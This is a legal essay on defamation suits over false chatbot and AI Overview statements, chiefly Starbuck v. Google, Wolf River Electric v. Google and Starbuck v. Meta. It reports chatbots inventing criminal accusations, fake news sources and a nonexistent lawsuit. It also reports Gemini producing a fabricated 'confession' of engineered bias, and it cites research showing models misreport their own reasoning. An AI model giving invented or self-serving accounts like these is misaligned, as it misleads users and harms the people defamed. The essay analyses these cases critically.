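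A publisher's conduct after printing a story usually proves little about what it knew beforehand. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court held that the *Times*'s failure to retract at the commissioner's demand was not adequate evidence of actual malice. But each answer a chatbot gives is a new publication. If Google's staff read the letters and did not change the system, the company was in much the same position as a newspaper that reprints a false story after its subject has told it the story is false.

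That comparison works best when the chatbots repeat the same story. If the letters mentioned the Capitol riot, Google had been warned about that exact falsehood before its chatbots produced it four more times. In the complaint, the shooting story appears only in October, with a victim's name and a parking lot in Nashville, so a letter sent in August may well not have mentioned it. For statements like that one, Starbuck would have to argue that Google knew they were probably false because its system kept producing false claims that he had committed crimes.

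That argument is better than the one Walters lost on. OpenAI could say that any particular ChatGPT answer was probably true. But if Starbuck is right that every criminal accusation Google's chatbots had made against him was invented, anyone at Google who knew this would have had good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

The dates of the statements may matter as well. Half of the 22 date from the week after the second letter, and Google could reasonably say that it needed more time to investigate and change a system. By 17 October, eleven weeks had passed since the first letter. So the timing is better for Starbuck on the later statements, though the letters are less likely to have covered them.

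The posts on X are weaker evidence because they concerned different falsehoods from an older chatbot. Adams kept them in the case because Google had merged Bard into Gemini, so the two might share a "defamatory design". Still, Starbuck complained before any of the 22 statements appeared, whereas Walters had given no such warning. Unlike Walters, though, Starbuck has not yet had to prove anything.

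### Invented sources

Starbuck also points to sources that Google's chatbots made up. The chatbots attributed a nonexistent *Wall Street Journal* article about sexual misconduct to a real reporter at the paper, and gave links that were dead or led to a news site's general landing page.

American courts accept that a fabricated story can be evidence of actual malice, and Adams briefly applied that rule here, though neither side had argued the point directly. The rule exists because a reporter who invents an interview knows it never took place, but when a language model invents an article, nobody at the company knows about it. Applying the rule to chatbots without adjustment would make nearly every hallucinated citation evidence of actual malice, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that some person had the guilty state of mind.

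The invented sources may help Starbuck mainly by supporting his argument about the letters. A company that receives a complaint about a real newspaper report may not be able to tell who is right. But an employee can find out in a few minutes that a report does not exist, so Google would struggle to argue that it was unsure whom to believe. The fake articles also make the accusations more convincing to readers, who are less likely to remember a general warning about mistakes when a named journalist seems to vouch for the story.

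### The chatbot's "admission"

On 9 September 2025, Gemini wrote in reply to a user that it had a "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck. It called this "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. It also wrote that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had ignored its attempts to report the problem. The subtitle of Calvert's commentary, *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026), refers to a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker".

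The Delaware Superior Court also let Starbuck rely on the AI's statements about its own programming. Judge Adams thought it possible that Google's AI could examine its programming, that it knew Google had built it to defame people like Starbuck, and that it had reported this accurately. "Sensational as that theory may be," she wrote, she would not disregard it before evidence had been gathered.

Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced the bias statement. It objected to the number of users on the ground that Starbuck wanted the court to believe that the chatbot routinely misrepresents the truth about him and then to believe the chatbot. Adams replied that this amounted to asking her to infer that Google's AI never told the truth. She was right that an unreliable source is sometimes correct. A better objection would be that Gemini had no access to the number of people who had received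 a certain answer, which would be in usage records that a chatbot does not normally see. The number also fits the claim poorly because, based on the complaint, it appears to date from 9 September, before Gemini generated the last four of the 22 statements.

Research on models' descriptions of themselves gives the judge's theory a little support. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code, using examples that never described the behaviour. When asked about themselves afterwards, the models tended to describe themselves as risk-seeking or their code as insecure. So a model can sometimes report a tendency it acquired in training, but it does not follow that it can report who put the tendency there or why.

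Other experiments show that a model's account of its own reasons can be misleading. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. If models' explanations leave out a cause that is present in the conversation, there is little reason to trust Gemini's account of the political motives of Google's executives. More likely, a user pressed it about its false answers and it continued the conversation with a plausible confession.

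The complaint gives examples of chatbot admissions that were themselves wrong. In 2023 Bard generated a statement that Google had acknowledged its error and apologised to Starbuck, which he says never happened. In August 2025 Gemma generated an answer that described its allegations of sexual abuse as fabricated, then stated that the women it had invented were complaining about mistreatment at work.

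In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh calls the chatbot's concessions "red herrings" and doubts that they are evidence of the facts, let alone admissions by Google. American rules of evidence generally treat a "statement" as something a person says, so Gemini's text differs from an email by a Google executive. A claimant who uses a machine's output to prove a fact usually has to show that the process behind it gives accurate results, but Starbuck argues that Gemini's process does not.

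If Google had deliberately biased its AI, there would be better evidence in its instructions to the people who rate answers, its choice of training text and its internal messages. Starbuck does offer one relevant comparison, in which Bard wrote arguments for executing him but refused to write them about "AOC", the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A proper test would ask the same system identical questions about many people of different politics, with no earlier conversation to influence the answers.

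The office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to Google that Gemma had also invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her, along with fake links. The incident fits the theory of political bias, but it fits equally well with the possibility that the model will invent accusations against almost anybody when the question mentions rape, as the question about her did.

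### Bringing knowledge home to a person

Even if the letters contained everything Starbuck needs, he would still have to connect them to particular people. Under the rule that Adams took from *Page v. Oath*, a 2022 Delaware Supreme Court decision, actual malice in a suit against an institution must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. In *Sullivan*, the same principle kept the *Times*'s own files from counting as its knowledge.

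Adams also cited *Dongguk University v. Yale*, a 2013 federal appeals court decision that illustrates the rule. Dongguk, a Korean university, had hired an art historian based on a forged Yale doctorate that a Yale administrator had mistakenly confirmed. Yale later publicly denied ever confirming the degree. Its own records showed otherwise, but Dongguk lost because it could not show that the people who made the denials knew or suspected that the denials were false.

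In a newsroom the responsible people are fairly easy to find, because a reporter wrote the sentence and an editor read it. At an AI company some staff choose the training text, others write the model's instructions, and others run the filters or answer legal letters, but none of them reads an answer before the user does. Google's lawyers may have known about the accusations against Starbuck without controlling the model, while an engineer who could have added a filter may never have heard of him. If a court refuses to combine what the lawyers and the engineer knew, the claim fails, even though together they had the warning and the power to act on it.

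Google argued that letters to its legal department did not count as notice to the people responsible for its AI's output. Adams would not rule out that the legal department was among those people. She stressed that there was hardly any case law on how the rule works for an "alleged AI defamer", and that many people work together to build and manage such a tool. When she described what Starbuck might prove, she also focused on the people who police the output rather than on an author. That seems a sensible way to adapt the rule, since the people who can stop a statement are the closest thing a chatbot has to an editor, but no higher court has endorsed it.

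The rule creates a perverse incentive, because a company whose engineers never see complaints is better protected than one that passes them on. Existing law partly limits this. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper had access to tapes that might have disproved its story, but nobody there listened to them. The Supreme Court held that "purposeful avoidance of the truth" can amount to actual malice. That rule might cover a company that deliberately kept complaints from its engineers, but probably not one that was merely disorganised.

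*Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, published by Bloomberg Government, suggests that courts may ask whether a company was reckless in designing or maintaining a model, or in failing to correct it after notice. *Defamation by AI* (2026), a preprint, proposes changing the test to "redistributed actual malice", under which developers would face heavier liability once they had notice of a specific falsehood. Businesses that deploy the model would be liable for negligence, depending on the context, and users who repeat its claims would still face the ordinary test.

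Browning asks whether the actual malice standard means anything when a machine made the statement, and thinks AI libels may strengthen the campaign to overturn *Sullivan*. The Supreme Court passed up a chance to reconsider *Sullivan* in mid-2026, when it declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's appeal in his suit against CNN, as Techdirt's *actual malice* page reports. Justice Clarence Thomas again criticised the standard.

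### Notice and blocking

Volokh has given the most detailed account of what a company should have to do after a warning. *Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) sets out his proposal, which he calls "notice-and-blocking". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* gives the steps from a draft of the article. The process starts when someone complains that a chatbot has, for example, attributed invented quotations to a newspaper and reported a prosecution that never happened.

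An employee can then search for the quotations and the case. If they do not exist, the company adds the accusation to a table of claims its chatbot should not make. After the model writes an answer, a separate program compares the answer with the table and removes any match, so nobody has to retrain the model. Volokh argues that if the company does not do this fairly promptly and the accusation keeps appearing, it is publishing a falsehood knowingly or recklessly.

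Volokh concedes that such a filter would block some innocent sentences and miss some reworded accusations. He therefore asks only for reasonable steps, and would make the company prove it if it claims that it cannot take even those. The duty would not cover real disputes, as when a chatbot accurately repeats a credible newspaper's allegation and its subject denies it. Volokh answers the objection that no employee wrote the words by comparing the company to a bookseller, who does not write the books in the shop but can be liable for continuing to sell one after learning that it is libellous.

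The filter would have difficulty with Starbuck's case. Volokh's example involves a fixed accusation that the model repeats, but Google's chatbots invented more than a dozen accusers with different names and stories. A table of known falsehoods would have caught the Capitol riot accusation and missed most of the rest. Google would have needed a broader filter, perhaps one that blocks any criminal accusation against Starbuck unless the system has found a real article that supports it, which looks feasible for a chatbot that can search the web.

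A cruder filter blocks a person's name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer when it was about to write the name of Jonathan Turley, a law professor it had once falsely accused. This stops the libel, but it also blocks true statements about the person and about anyone with the same name. Filters on Google's servers can't control the copies of Gemma that people download and run themselves.

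The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) proposes requiring much more of the victim. The notice would have to identify the exact prompt and output and explain why the claim is false. The claimant would also have to show concrete harm and unreasonable inaction by the company, and would lose if the user had asked for the accusation or suggested it. These conditions would protect companies from vague complaints. But victims rarely have the prompt, because people usually learn what a chatbot has written about them from someone else, as Starbuck says he did from a woman whose mothers' group had looked him up. Requiring the exact output also makes little sense for a system that words its answer differently each time.

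Neither proposal helps the first victim of a falsehood. The charity bookkeeper who loses her job over a single invented accusation has had no chance to warn anyone. As a private figure she could still sue for negligence, but a public figure in her position would have no claim unless the company already had some other reason to doubt what its chatbot wrote about that person.

### Questions left for later

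Google argued that because it warned users its answers could be inaccurate, no reasonable reader would have believed them and it could not have acted with actual malice. The Delaware Superior Court declined to decide the question because nobody had shown which warning appeared to which user. Google had also cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim that the falsehood was intentional. Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that disclaimers do not make AI companies immune to libel claims. Disclaimers are also a poor answer to a specific complaint, just as a newspaper that knows a story is false cannot protect itself by printing a notice that it sometimes makes mistakes.

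Starbuck will also have to prove that someone else read the 22 statements. Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, reports Google's position that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to obtain them and had not named anyone who was misled. Adams held that he did not have to name recipients yet. She relied heavily on Gemini's figure of 2.8 million users, inferring that some of them must have received the statements. If Gemini invented that figure too, he will need to identify actual recipients.

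Starbuck alleges that his children and colleagues saw some of the statements, and that two strangers asked him about things they had heard or read from Google's AI. But he says only that those two encounters happened in 2025, and if they happened before August, they cannot concern the 22 statements. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the strangers would eventually have to be identified and questioned. Delaware law helps him on one point that hurt Walters, because a claimant there does not have to show that the reader believed the accusation.

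Delaware courts have also not decided whether a chatbot's output can be defamatory at all. Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can, and Adams took no position. She also did not have to resolve any argument about section 230. The Hoover Institution's summary of Volokh and Bambauer's discussion treats that section as offering no protection for AI-generated text.

Starbuck is seeking more than $15 million and a permanent order barring Google from republishing any statements the court finds defamatory. The Superior Court cannot grant that order on its own, so his lawyers plan to move the case to Delaware's Court of Chancery or have the trial judge sit as a member of it. They plan to do this only after a trial has established that the statements are false.

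## Wolf River Electric v. Google: negligence towards a private business

Starbuck has to show that particular people at Google knew or suspected that its chatbots were defaming him. A private claimant usually has to show only that the company was careless. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Isanti, Minnesota, brought the American case that comes closest to testing this standard. The company has about 200 employees, according to Haynes Boone. It sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025 over AI Overviews that described a lawsuit nobody had filed.

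### The lawsuit that did not exist

According to Wolf River Electric's original complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), employees found an Overview on 2 September 2024 stating that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices, including hidden fees and misleading claims about savings. The Attorney General has never sued Wolf River.

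The Overview cited four pages. Two were about a real lawsuit that the Attorney General brought against other solar companies in April 2022, and neither mentions Wolf River. The others were a *Star Tribune* article about hidden fees in solar sales and a customer's review of Wolf River. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that none of the cited pages mentioned the company. Wolf River makes the narrower claim that the article and the review contain nothing about such a lawsuit. Google's system probably retrieved accurate material about several solar firms and merged it, as in the example of the two Hartwells.

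Google's answers changed with the wording of the search. One dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024, when the Attorney General did sue four solar lenders, though Wolf River does not lend money. A third listed Wolf River among companies sued by a state office that had recovered over $300,000 for consumers. Some answers advised dissatisfied customers to contact the Attorney General, and Wolf River says several did.

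Google's search box was suggesting "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name. That weakens an objection Google could raise, that people who search for the phrase prompt the model to mention a lawsuit. Google says its suggestions reflect what other people search for, so the rumour, the suggestions and the summaries may have reinforced one another.

### What Wolf River says it lost

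The complaint lists three customers who cancelled in March 2025. One cancelled a $39,680 solar system. Another cancelled a $150,000 system even after Wolf River's chief executive had assured him that the Overview was false. The third, a non-profit organisation, dropped solar and lighting projects worth $174,044.12, citing "several lawsuits in the last year". A fourth customer turned down a $26,400 proposal. The cancelled contracts total about $364,000, or $390,000 with the refused proposal.

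The complaint asks for more than $50,000 on each of three defamation counts. Minnesota's court rules require that wording for larger claims, so it gives very little indication of how much Wolf River is seeking. In a letter served with the complaint, Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and in its initial disclosures to Google in June 2025, it estimated damages of roughly $110 million to $210 million.

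The listed contracts fall far short of the totals claimed. The listed customers all pulled out between 3 and 11 March 2025, so none of them accounts for any of the $24.7 million claimed for 2024. PPC Land reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed more cancellations late that year, but the company will have to show how many of those customers had seen an Overview. It will also have to subtract what it saved by not buying and installing the panels, since a company that loses a $150,000 contract loses its profit on the job, not the whole price.

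### Back to Minnesota's courts

Google moved the case to federal court on 9 June 2025. A defendant has thirty days to do that once it can tell that the case qualifies, which here meant that the parties came from different states and more than $75,000 was at stake. On 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that Google could tell this on 14 March from the letter demanding $24.7 million, so it had missed the deadline, and he sent the case back to state court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* explains that Google would have preferred federal court because large companies tend to expect less local bias from federal judges and a better chance of early dismissal.

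The case is therefore back in the district court in Ramsey County. No court seems to have ruled since on whether Google was negligent, or on any other part of the claim itself.

### Why this is a cleaner test, and how Google could muddy it

Volokh thinks Wolf River's case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company can produce customers who believed the accusation and acted on it, with contract numbers and prices, and because it does not appear to be a public figure. The story about Walters had only one reader, who checked it, and Walters admitted that it had caused him no loss.

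A recent ruling in another case also helps Wolf River argue that readers take an Overview as fact. James Keene, the former FBI operative whom Overviews described as serving a life sentence, sued Google in Illinois. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let most of his claim continue on 14 September 2026. Google relied on *Walters*, on a warning that Overviews "may include mistakes", and on a link to a Wikipedia page that would have corrected the error. Durkin answered that somebody who searches for Keene's net worth wants facts, whereas Riehl, in *Walters*, had deliberately asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work. A citation makes a statement look checked, so readers have less reason to click the link. Durkin did not consider the warning because the parties disagreed about whether it had appeared.

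Wolf River's complaint describes a weaker warning than the one in *Walters*. Google's warning read "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional", and users saw it only if they clicked "Show more".

Wolf River's status as a private figure is less secure than most commentary assumes. Google could argue that solar sales practices were already a public controversy in Minnesota, since the Attorney General had sued over them twice, and that Wolf River, which PPC Land describes as the state's largest solar contractor, was part of it. Wolf River would reply that nobody was debating its own conduct until Google's system invented a lawsuit, and that selling solar panels does not amount to joining a public debate about them. Wolf River probably has the stronger argument under the ordinary test for public figures.

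But in *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a corporation suing a media defendant must prove actual malice if the statement concerns a matter of legitimate public interest in the area where it appeared. A lawsuit by the state over hidden fees sounds like such a matter. Google would still have to persuade the court that a search engine's summary makes it a media defendant, and that the public has a legitimate interest in a lawsuit that never existed. If Google succeeds on both points, Wolf River will be in much the same position as Starbuck.

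The later version of the complaint may matter because its claimants are the company and four of its officers. Some Overviews mentioned each of them by name, as Volokh noted in June 2025. *Jadwin* lets private individuals win by proving negligence. The officers could keep a negligence claim alive if the company lost its own, but only for the harm to their own reputations, and the cancelled contracts belonged to the company.

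Even if Wolf River counts as private, under the *Gertz* limits on damages it cannot get punitive damages, or the presumed damages that its letter also demanded, without proving actual malice, unless the subject is of no public concern. Minnesota's Court of Appeals held in September 2025 that one customer's bad review of a dentist was not a matter of public concern, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Court of Appeals* (2025). An accusation that the state is prosecuting a large contractor for cheating homeowners is much harder to treat as a private matter. So what Wolf River can recover for negligence alone probably depends on how many lost sales it can trace to the Overviews.

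### What Google might have been careless about

Negligence by a newspaper usually means that somebody failed to check a particular story. No one at Google checks individual Overviews, but software could. The cited pages were available when Google's system wrote its summary, whereas ChatGPT had no such pages when it wrote about Walters. A program could have looked for a passage that names Wolf River and reports a lawsuit against it, and withheld the accusation if it found none. Searching the cited pages only for the company's name would not have been enough, because the customer's review was about Wolf River.

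Whether Google should have built such a check is a question about design, and Walters lost on that question partly because Georgia judges a publisher by the standards of its profession. Minnesota's standard, also from *Jadwin*, is what a reasonable person would have done, and industry practice seems to count only as evidence. That would make it harder for Google to win by showing that its rivals' summaries are no better.

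Carelessness is easiest to explain to a jury when it follows a complaint. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that in at least six American cases over AI-made content, many claimants alleged that the falsehood kept appearing after they had told the company. Google says that in Wolf River's case it "acted quickly to fix it". PPC Land reports that a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still brought up the lawsuit on 11 November 2025, eight months after Google received the complaint. Keene's allegations are more serious. He complained three times in 2025, and Bot Mutiny reports that an Overview in June 2026 repeated, almost word for word, that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina.

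For Keene, a limited public figure, the repetition is evidence of what people at Google knew. A private claimant can use the same evidence without identifying an individual at fault. A failure to pass complaints from lawyers to engineers may defeat a claim of actual malice, but it looks like ordinary corporate carelessness.

The argument has a gap in Wolf River's case, though. The original complaint mentions no request to Google in the six months between the discovery and the lawsuit. Google received the court papers on 14 March 2025, after every customer named in the complaint had withdrawn. Unless Wolf River can prove an earlier warning or later losses, it needs the argument about design.

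### Putting numbers on a precaution

The usual way to think about that argument comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. The federal judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is owed if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss:

B < P × L

If a precaution prevents only some of the accidents, the right-hand side should include only the harm it prevents.

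Suppose a search engine answers ten million queries with AI summaries. All the figures here are invented. One summary in 100,000 contains a damaging falsehood, and the average victim loses $20,000. For one cent per query, the company could have a second program compare each summary with its sources, which would catch half of the falsehoods. The right-hand column is for a more reliable system, which makes one such mistake in ten million summaries.

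| | One falsehood per 100,000 queries | One falsehood per ten million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging falsehoods | 100 | 1 |
| Harm without the check | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Harm the check prevents, on average | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the check | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Is the check owed? | Yes | No |

The less reliable company is negligent if it leaves the check out, because it saves $100,000 by letting other people lose $1 million. The more reliable company is not negligent, though it knows that it will defame somebody. The dividing line is one falsehood per million queries, where the check costs as much as the harm it prevents. This answers Judge Cason's worry that liability for known errors would amount to liability without fault, because the duty ends where further precautions would cost more than the harm they prevent. Under this rule, the one victim in the right-hand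 column bears a $20,000 loss without compensation.

The second result depends on the company checking every summary. Most summaries are about recipes or train times and cannot defame anyone. If the company checked only the one percent that accuse a named person or business of something, the check would cost $1,000. If that check still caught half of the falsehoods, it would prevent $10,000 of harm on average, and even the more reliable company would have a duty to do it, as long as picking out the accusations cost less than $9,000. Claimants will have a stronger case if they propose a narrow precaution like this one than if they demand accuracy in general.

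The calculation omits the side effects of checking, which slows the answer and sometimes blocks a true accusation, hurting the customers of a firm that really is cheating them. In the left-hand column, these side effects would have to cost more than $900,000 to change the result. The average loss is also hard to estimate, since most falsehoods about a business probably cost it nothing and a few cost it a great deal. The error rate, which matters most, is in the company's records. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and Hand himself conceded in a later case that the quantities can hardly be measured.

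### Section 230

Google may have a defence under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, even if it was negligent. Congress passed the section in 1996, after a New York court had treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts because it moderated them. The section protects a service only for information provided by "another information content provider", meaning someone else who is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing that information.

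American courts have read this protection very broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service is immune even if it ignores complaints about a user's post. In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), cited in Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court protected Google from a suit over fraudulent advertisements, even though Google's own tool had suggested wording to the advertisers.

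Google's best precedent is probably *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). A search for Colin O'Kroley's name brought up an extract from a list of court cases in which the words "indecency with a child", from the neighbouring entry, appeared just before his name. He had never faced such a charge. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune, because automatically trimming and displaying another site's text did not make Google its author. Google could describe an Overview as a longer extract. The statute's definition of protected services also includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a summary is a kind of digest.

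However, every word in O'Kroley's search result came from somebody else's page, whereas Google's model generated the sentence about Wolf River, and the cited pages do not contain its accusation. Wolf River therefore alleges that Google acted as an "information content provider" and that the statements appear only on Google's platform. Providing a service that can digest content does not help Google if nobody else provided the disputed information. Volokh takes this view. Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned the same way during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), when he suggested that text written by AI goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting, but the Court decided the case without ruling on section 230.

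The argument for authorship is much stronger than the opposing argument when the summary adds an accusation, but it weakens as the summary becomes more faithful to its sources. If a newspaper had falsely reported the lawsuit and the Overview had repeated it, Google could plausibly say that the newspaper provided the information. Wolf River's case is mixed because it denies that any cited page reported a lawsuit against it, but does not deny that the *Star Tribune* article mentions high-pressure selling. A court could hold Google responsible for the invented lawsuit and protect it for complaints that came from the sources.

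Another reason to read the section this way is that a victim can sue a user who posts a libel, but would have nobody to sue if companies were immune for text that no other person wrote. Defenders of a wide immunity answer that companies facing these suits would stop summarising anything unfavourable about anyone, true or not, and that smaller developers could not afford the litigation.

No American court seems to have decided the question for a defamatory AI summary. In Minnesota, Hennepin County judge Rachna Sullivan refused to apply section 230 to the state's suit against TikTok, which had argued that the section covers its recommendation algorithm (The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2026). Her decision concerned consumer protection and money transmission, and it does not bind the judge in Ramsey County. A German court has already treated Overviews as Google's own statements, but Google plans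 to appeal (Foo, 2026).

### Suing over a defective product

A claimant could instead treat the summary system as a defective product. In most states a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe. This would help the claimant because the court looks at the product and does not have to ask what anyone at the company knew. The source check in the worked example would be an obvious alternative design.

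Product liability law, however, developed to deal with physical injury and property damage. A company whose customers cancel because of a false statement has suffered purely economic loss, which normally has to be recovered through other kinds of claim. Courts have also hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, in a case brought by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida did let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, to the extent that they concerned the app's design, but that case was about a teenager's suicide rather than damage to a reputation.

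The constitutional rules would still apply if Wolf River sued over a defective product instead of defamation. The Supreme Court held in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) that a public figure could not avoid the actual malice requirement by suing over a parody for emotional distress instead of libel. A court would probably treat a suit over a "defective" accusation the same way and require some fault, as *Gertz* does. Even without that obstacle, Wolf River would in effect have to prove negligence in Minnesota, because the state's test for defective design is a test of reasonable care that balances the danger against the burden of avoiding it.

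In addition to libel, Wolf River sued under Minnesota's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a claim that may prove more useful. The Act covers false statements that disparage another company's goods or services, and it allows a court to order the practice to stop without proof of lost profits or intent to deceive. Google will probably object that the law is meant for dishonest traders, not search results, and an order restricting speech raises constitutional problems. If the claim survives, though, Wolf River could have the false statement about a lawsuit removed from Google's answers without showing that anyone had been careless.

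## Disputes that ended without a ruling: Meta, Microsoft and others

Wolf River's suit may produce a ruling on negligence. Several other complaints about false AI answers ended before any judge considered fault. Meta settled, Microsoft got the case against it moved to private arbitration, and two politicians complained without suing.

### Meta's chatbot and the Capitol riot

In August 2024 Robby Starbuck was campaigning against Harley-Davidson's diversity policies. A Harley dealer in Vermont responded with a screenshot from Meta AI, the chatbot built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. The screenshot showed false claims that Starbuck had been at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and was linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory. Starbuck had never used Meta AI, and when he tried it, it also produced a claim that he had been arrested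 for a misdemeanour.

Starbuck objected the same day, 5 August, according to his complaint in *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025). He tagged Mark Zuckerberg and three other executives on X, and his lawyer sent Meta's chief legal officer a letter with screenshots and an explanation of what was false. He attached this letter to his complaint, but nobody showed the Delaware judge the letters he later sent to Google. The letter to Meta expressly denies the accusation that Meta AI later repeated.

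Meta's outside lawyer replied on 8 August that the company was investigating. The next day a reply from a Facebook support address denied responsibility and suggested that he contact "the party responsible for posting the content", although nobody had posted it. The reply looks like a standard answer to complaints about users' posts, for which section 230 usually protects Meta.

On 23 August the lawyer told Starbuck's side by phone that Meta had made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate answers about him. She pointed to Meta AI's disclaimer, said that other companies' chatbots had given similar answers, and called the matter closed. Starbuck disputes that other chatbots did so, and quotes ChatGPT and Grok rejecting the accusation. But both answers mention Meta AI's error, so they must date from after the story became public and are weak evidence of what other chatbots were generating that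 August.

Despite the August changes, by 4 December 2024 Meta AI was again saying Starbuck had been at the riot, in answers to a relative and a colleague. By April 2025 Meta had blocked typed questions about him, and users who asked got the reply "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now". Starbuck then asked who had changed diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. Meta AI named him, and its next answer again mentioned "involvement in the January 6th Capitol riot".

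The filter therefore seems to have checked users' questions rather than the chatbot's answers. Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal calls for checking the answers. It would have suited this case better than the case against Google, because the core accusation hardly changed in nine months. Meta AI's voice feature apparently had no such block. On 21 April 2025 it told a colleague of Starbuck's that he had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the riot. When Starbuck questioned it himself, it suggested that the authorities consider removing his parental rights.

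### How strong was the case?

Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware on 29 April 2025, asking for more than $5 million over answers its chatbot gave on six occasions. He could describe who received the answer each time, which he has not managed to do in his case against Google. All six occasions came after he first complained to Meta.

Starbuck would still have had to prove actual malice. Three of the answers date from the week after his letter, when Meta could say it was still investigating. The other three came after the August changes. If the responsible people at Meta believed those changes had worked, they were not knowingly or recklessly repeating a falsehood in December, and their failure to check sounds more like negligence. Starbuck would have needed evidence from Meta's files, such as a test showing that the accusation still came up.

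His evidence of harm was also weaker than the complaint suggests. Five of the six recipients were colleagues or family. He alleges that insurers refused him cover and advertisers stayed away because of Meta AI, but his evidence for this is mostly timing.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised on X within about a day of the suit. He wrote that "the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem", as Parvini (2025) reports in *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*. This came from an executive speaking about his own company, unlike Gemini's "confession". Starbuck could probably have used the apology in court. It would have helped him prove that the fix failed, but not that anyone knew this in December. It also supports Meta's account that it had tried to fix the problem.

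### What the parties disclosed

Starbuck and Meta settled on 8 August 2025. Some later reports omit the settlement. Claims Journal, for example, wrote only that Starbuck "dropped" the case. In a joint statement printed in Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*, the parties described the matter as resolved "to our mutual satisfaction". Starbuck agreed to advise Meta's Product Policy team on reducing political bias and hallucinations in its AI.

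Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Meta declined to comment on any payment or on whether it pays Starbuck for his advice. The joint statement does not mention the riot or admit fault. It also omits two reforms that Starbuck, according to his complaint, had wanted from the start: an easy way for people to report falsehoods about themselves and a public explanation of what went wrong.

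In October 2025 Haynes Boone counted only a handful of reported AI defamation cases, most of them settled or still pending. No further settlement seems to have become public by early December 2026, though companies can settle complaints privately before anyone sues. Google is contesting Starbuck's similar claim.

### What a settlement can prove

Quinn Emanuel reasonably treats the Meta case as an example of how an ignored complaint gives a claimant leverage, but the settlement did not establish that Meta was liable. A settlement is a contract between the parties and sets no precedent. American rules of evidence generally bar a claimant from using one to prove that the disputed claim was valid.

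A company can also save money by settling a case it expects to win. If it cares only about cost, it should accept any settlement that costs less than

p × L + C

where p is its chance of losing, L is what it would then have to pay, and C is what it would still have to spend on its defence. Suppose a company faces a $5 million claim, thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing and expects to spend $1.5 million on lawyers. These figures are invented. It would come out ahead by paying anything up to $2 million, even though it expects to win nine times out of ten. A settlement also spares it from handing over internal messages about what its engineers knew.

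Meta also had political reasons to settle. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $25 million to end Donald Trump's suit over the suspension of his accounts after the Capitol riot. Michigan Public (2025) reported that outside lawyers thought Meta had a very strong defence in that case. Fortune (2025) linked the payment to a wider effort by technology companies to win favour with the new administration. Duffy points out that the Starbuck settlement came weeks after Trump signed an executive order against "woke" AI in federal purchasing. Starbuck alleges that on 4 April, before he sued, a Meta policy official asked him to help "amplify" the company's policy changes.

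So Meta had reasons to want Starbuck's goodwill whatever the merits of his claim. The claim may still have been strong, since a company would also settle a strong claim from a politically useful person. Choosing him as an adviser also had a drawback, because critics soon accused him of "peddling lies and pushing extremism" in the role, as PinkNews' *New anti-DEI Meta AI advisor Robby Starbuck accused of 'peddling lies'* (2025) reports.

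### Battle v. Microsoft: when the victim has an account

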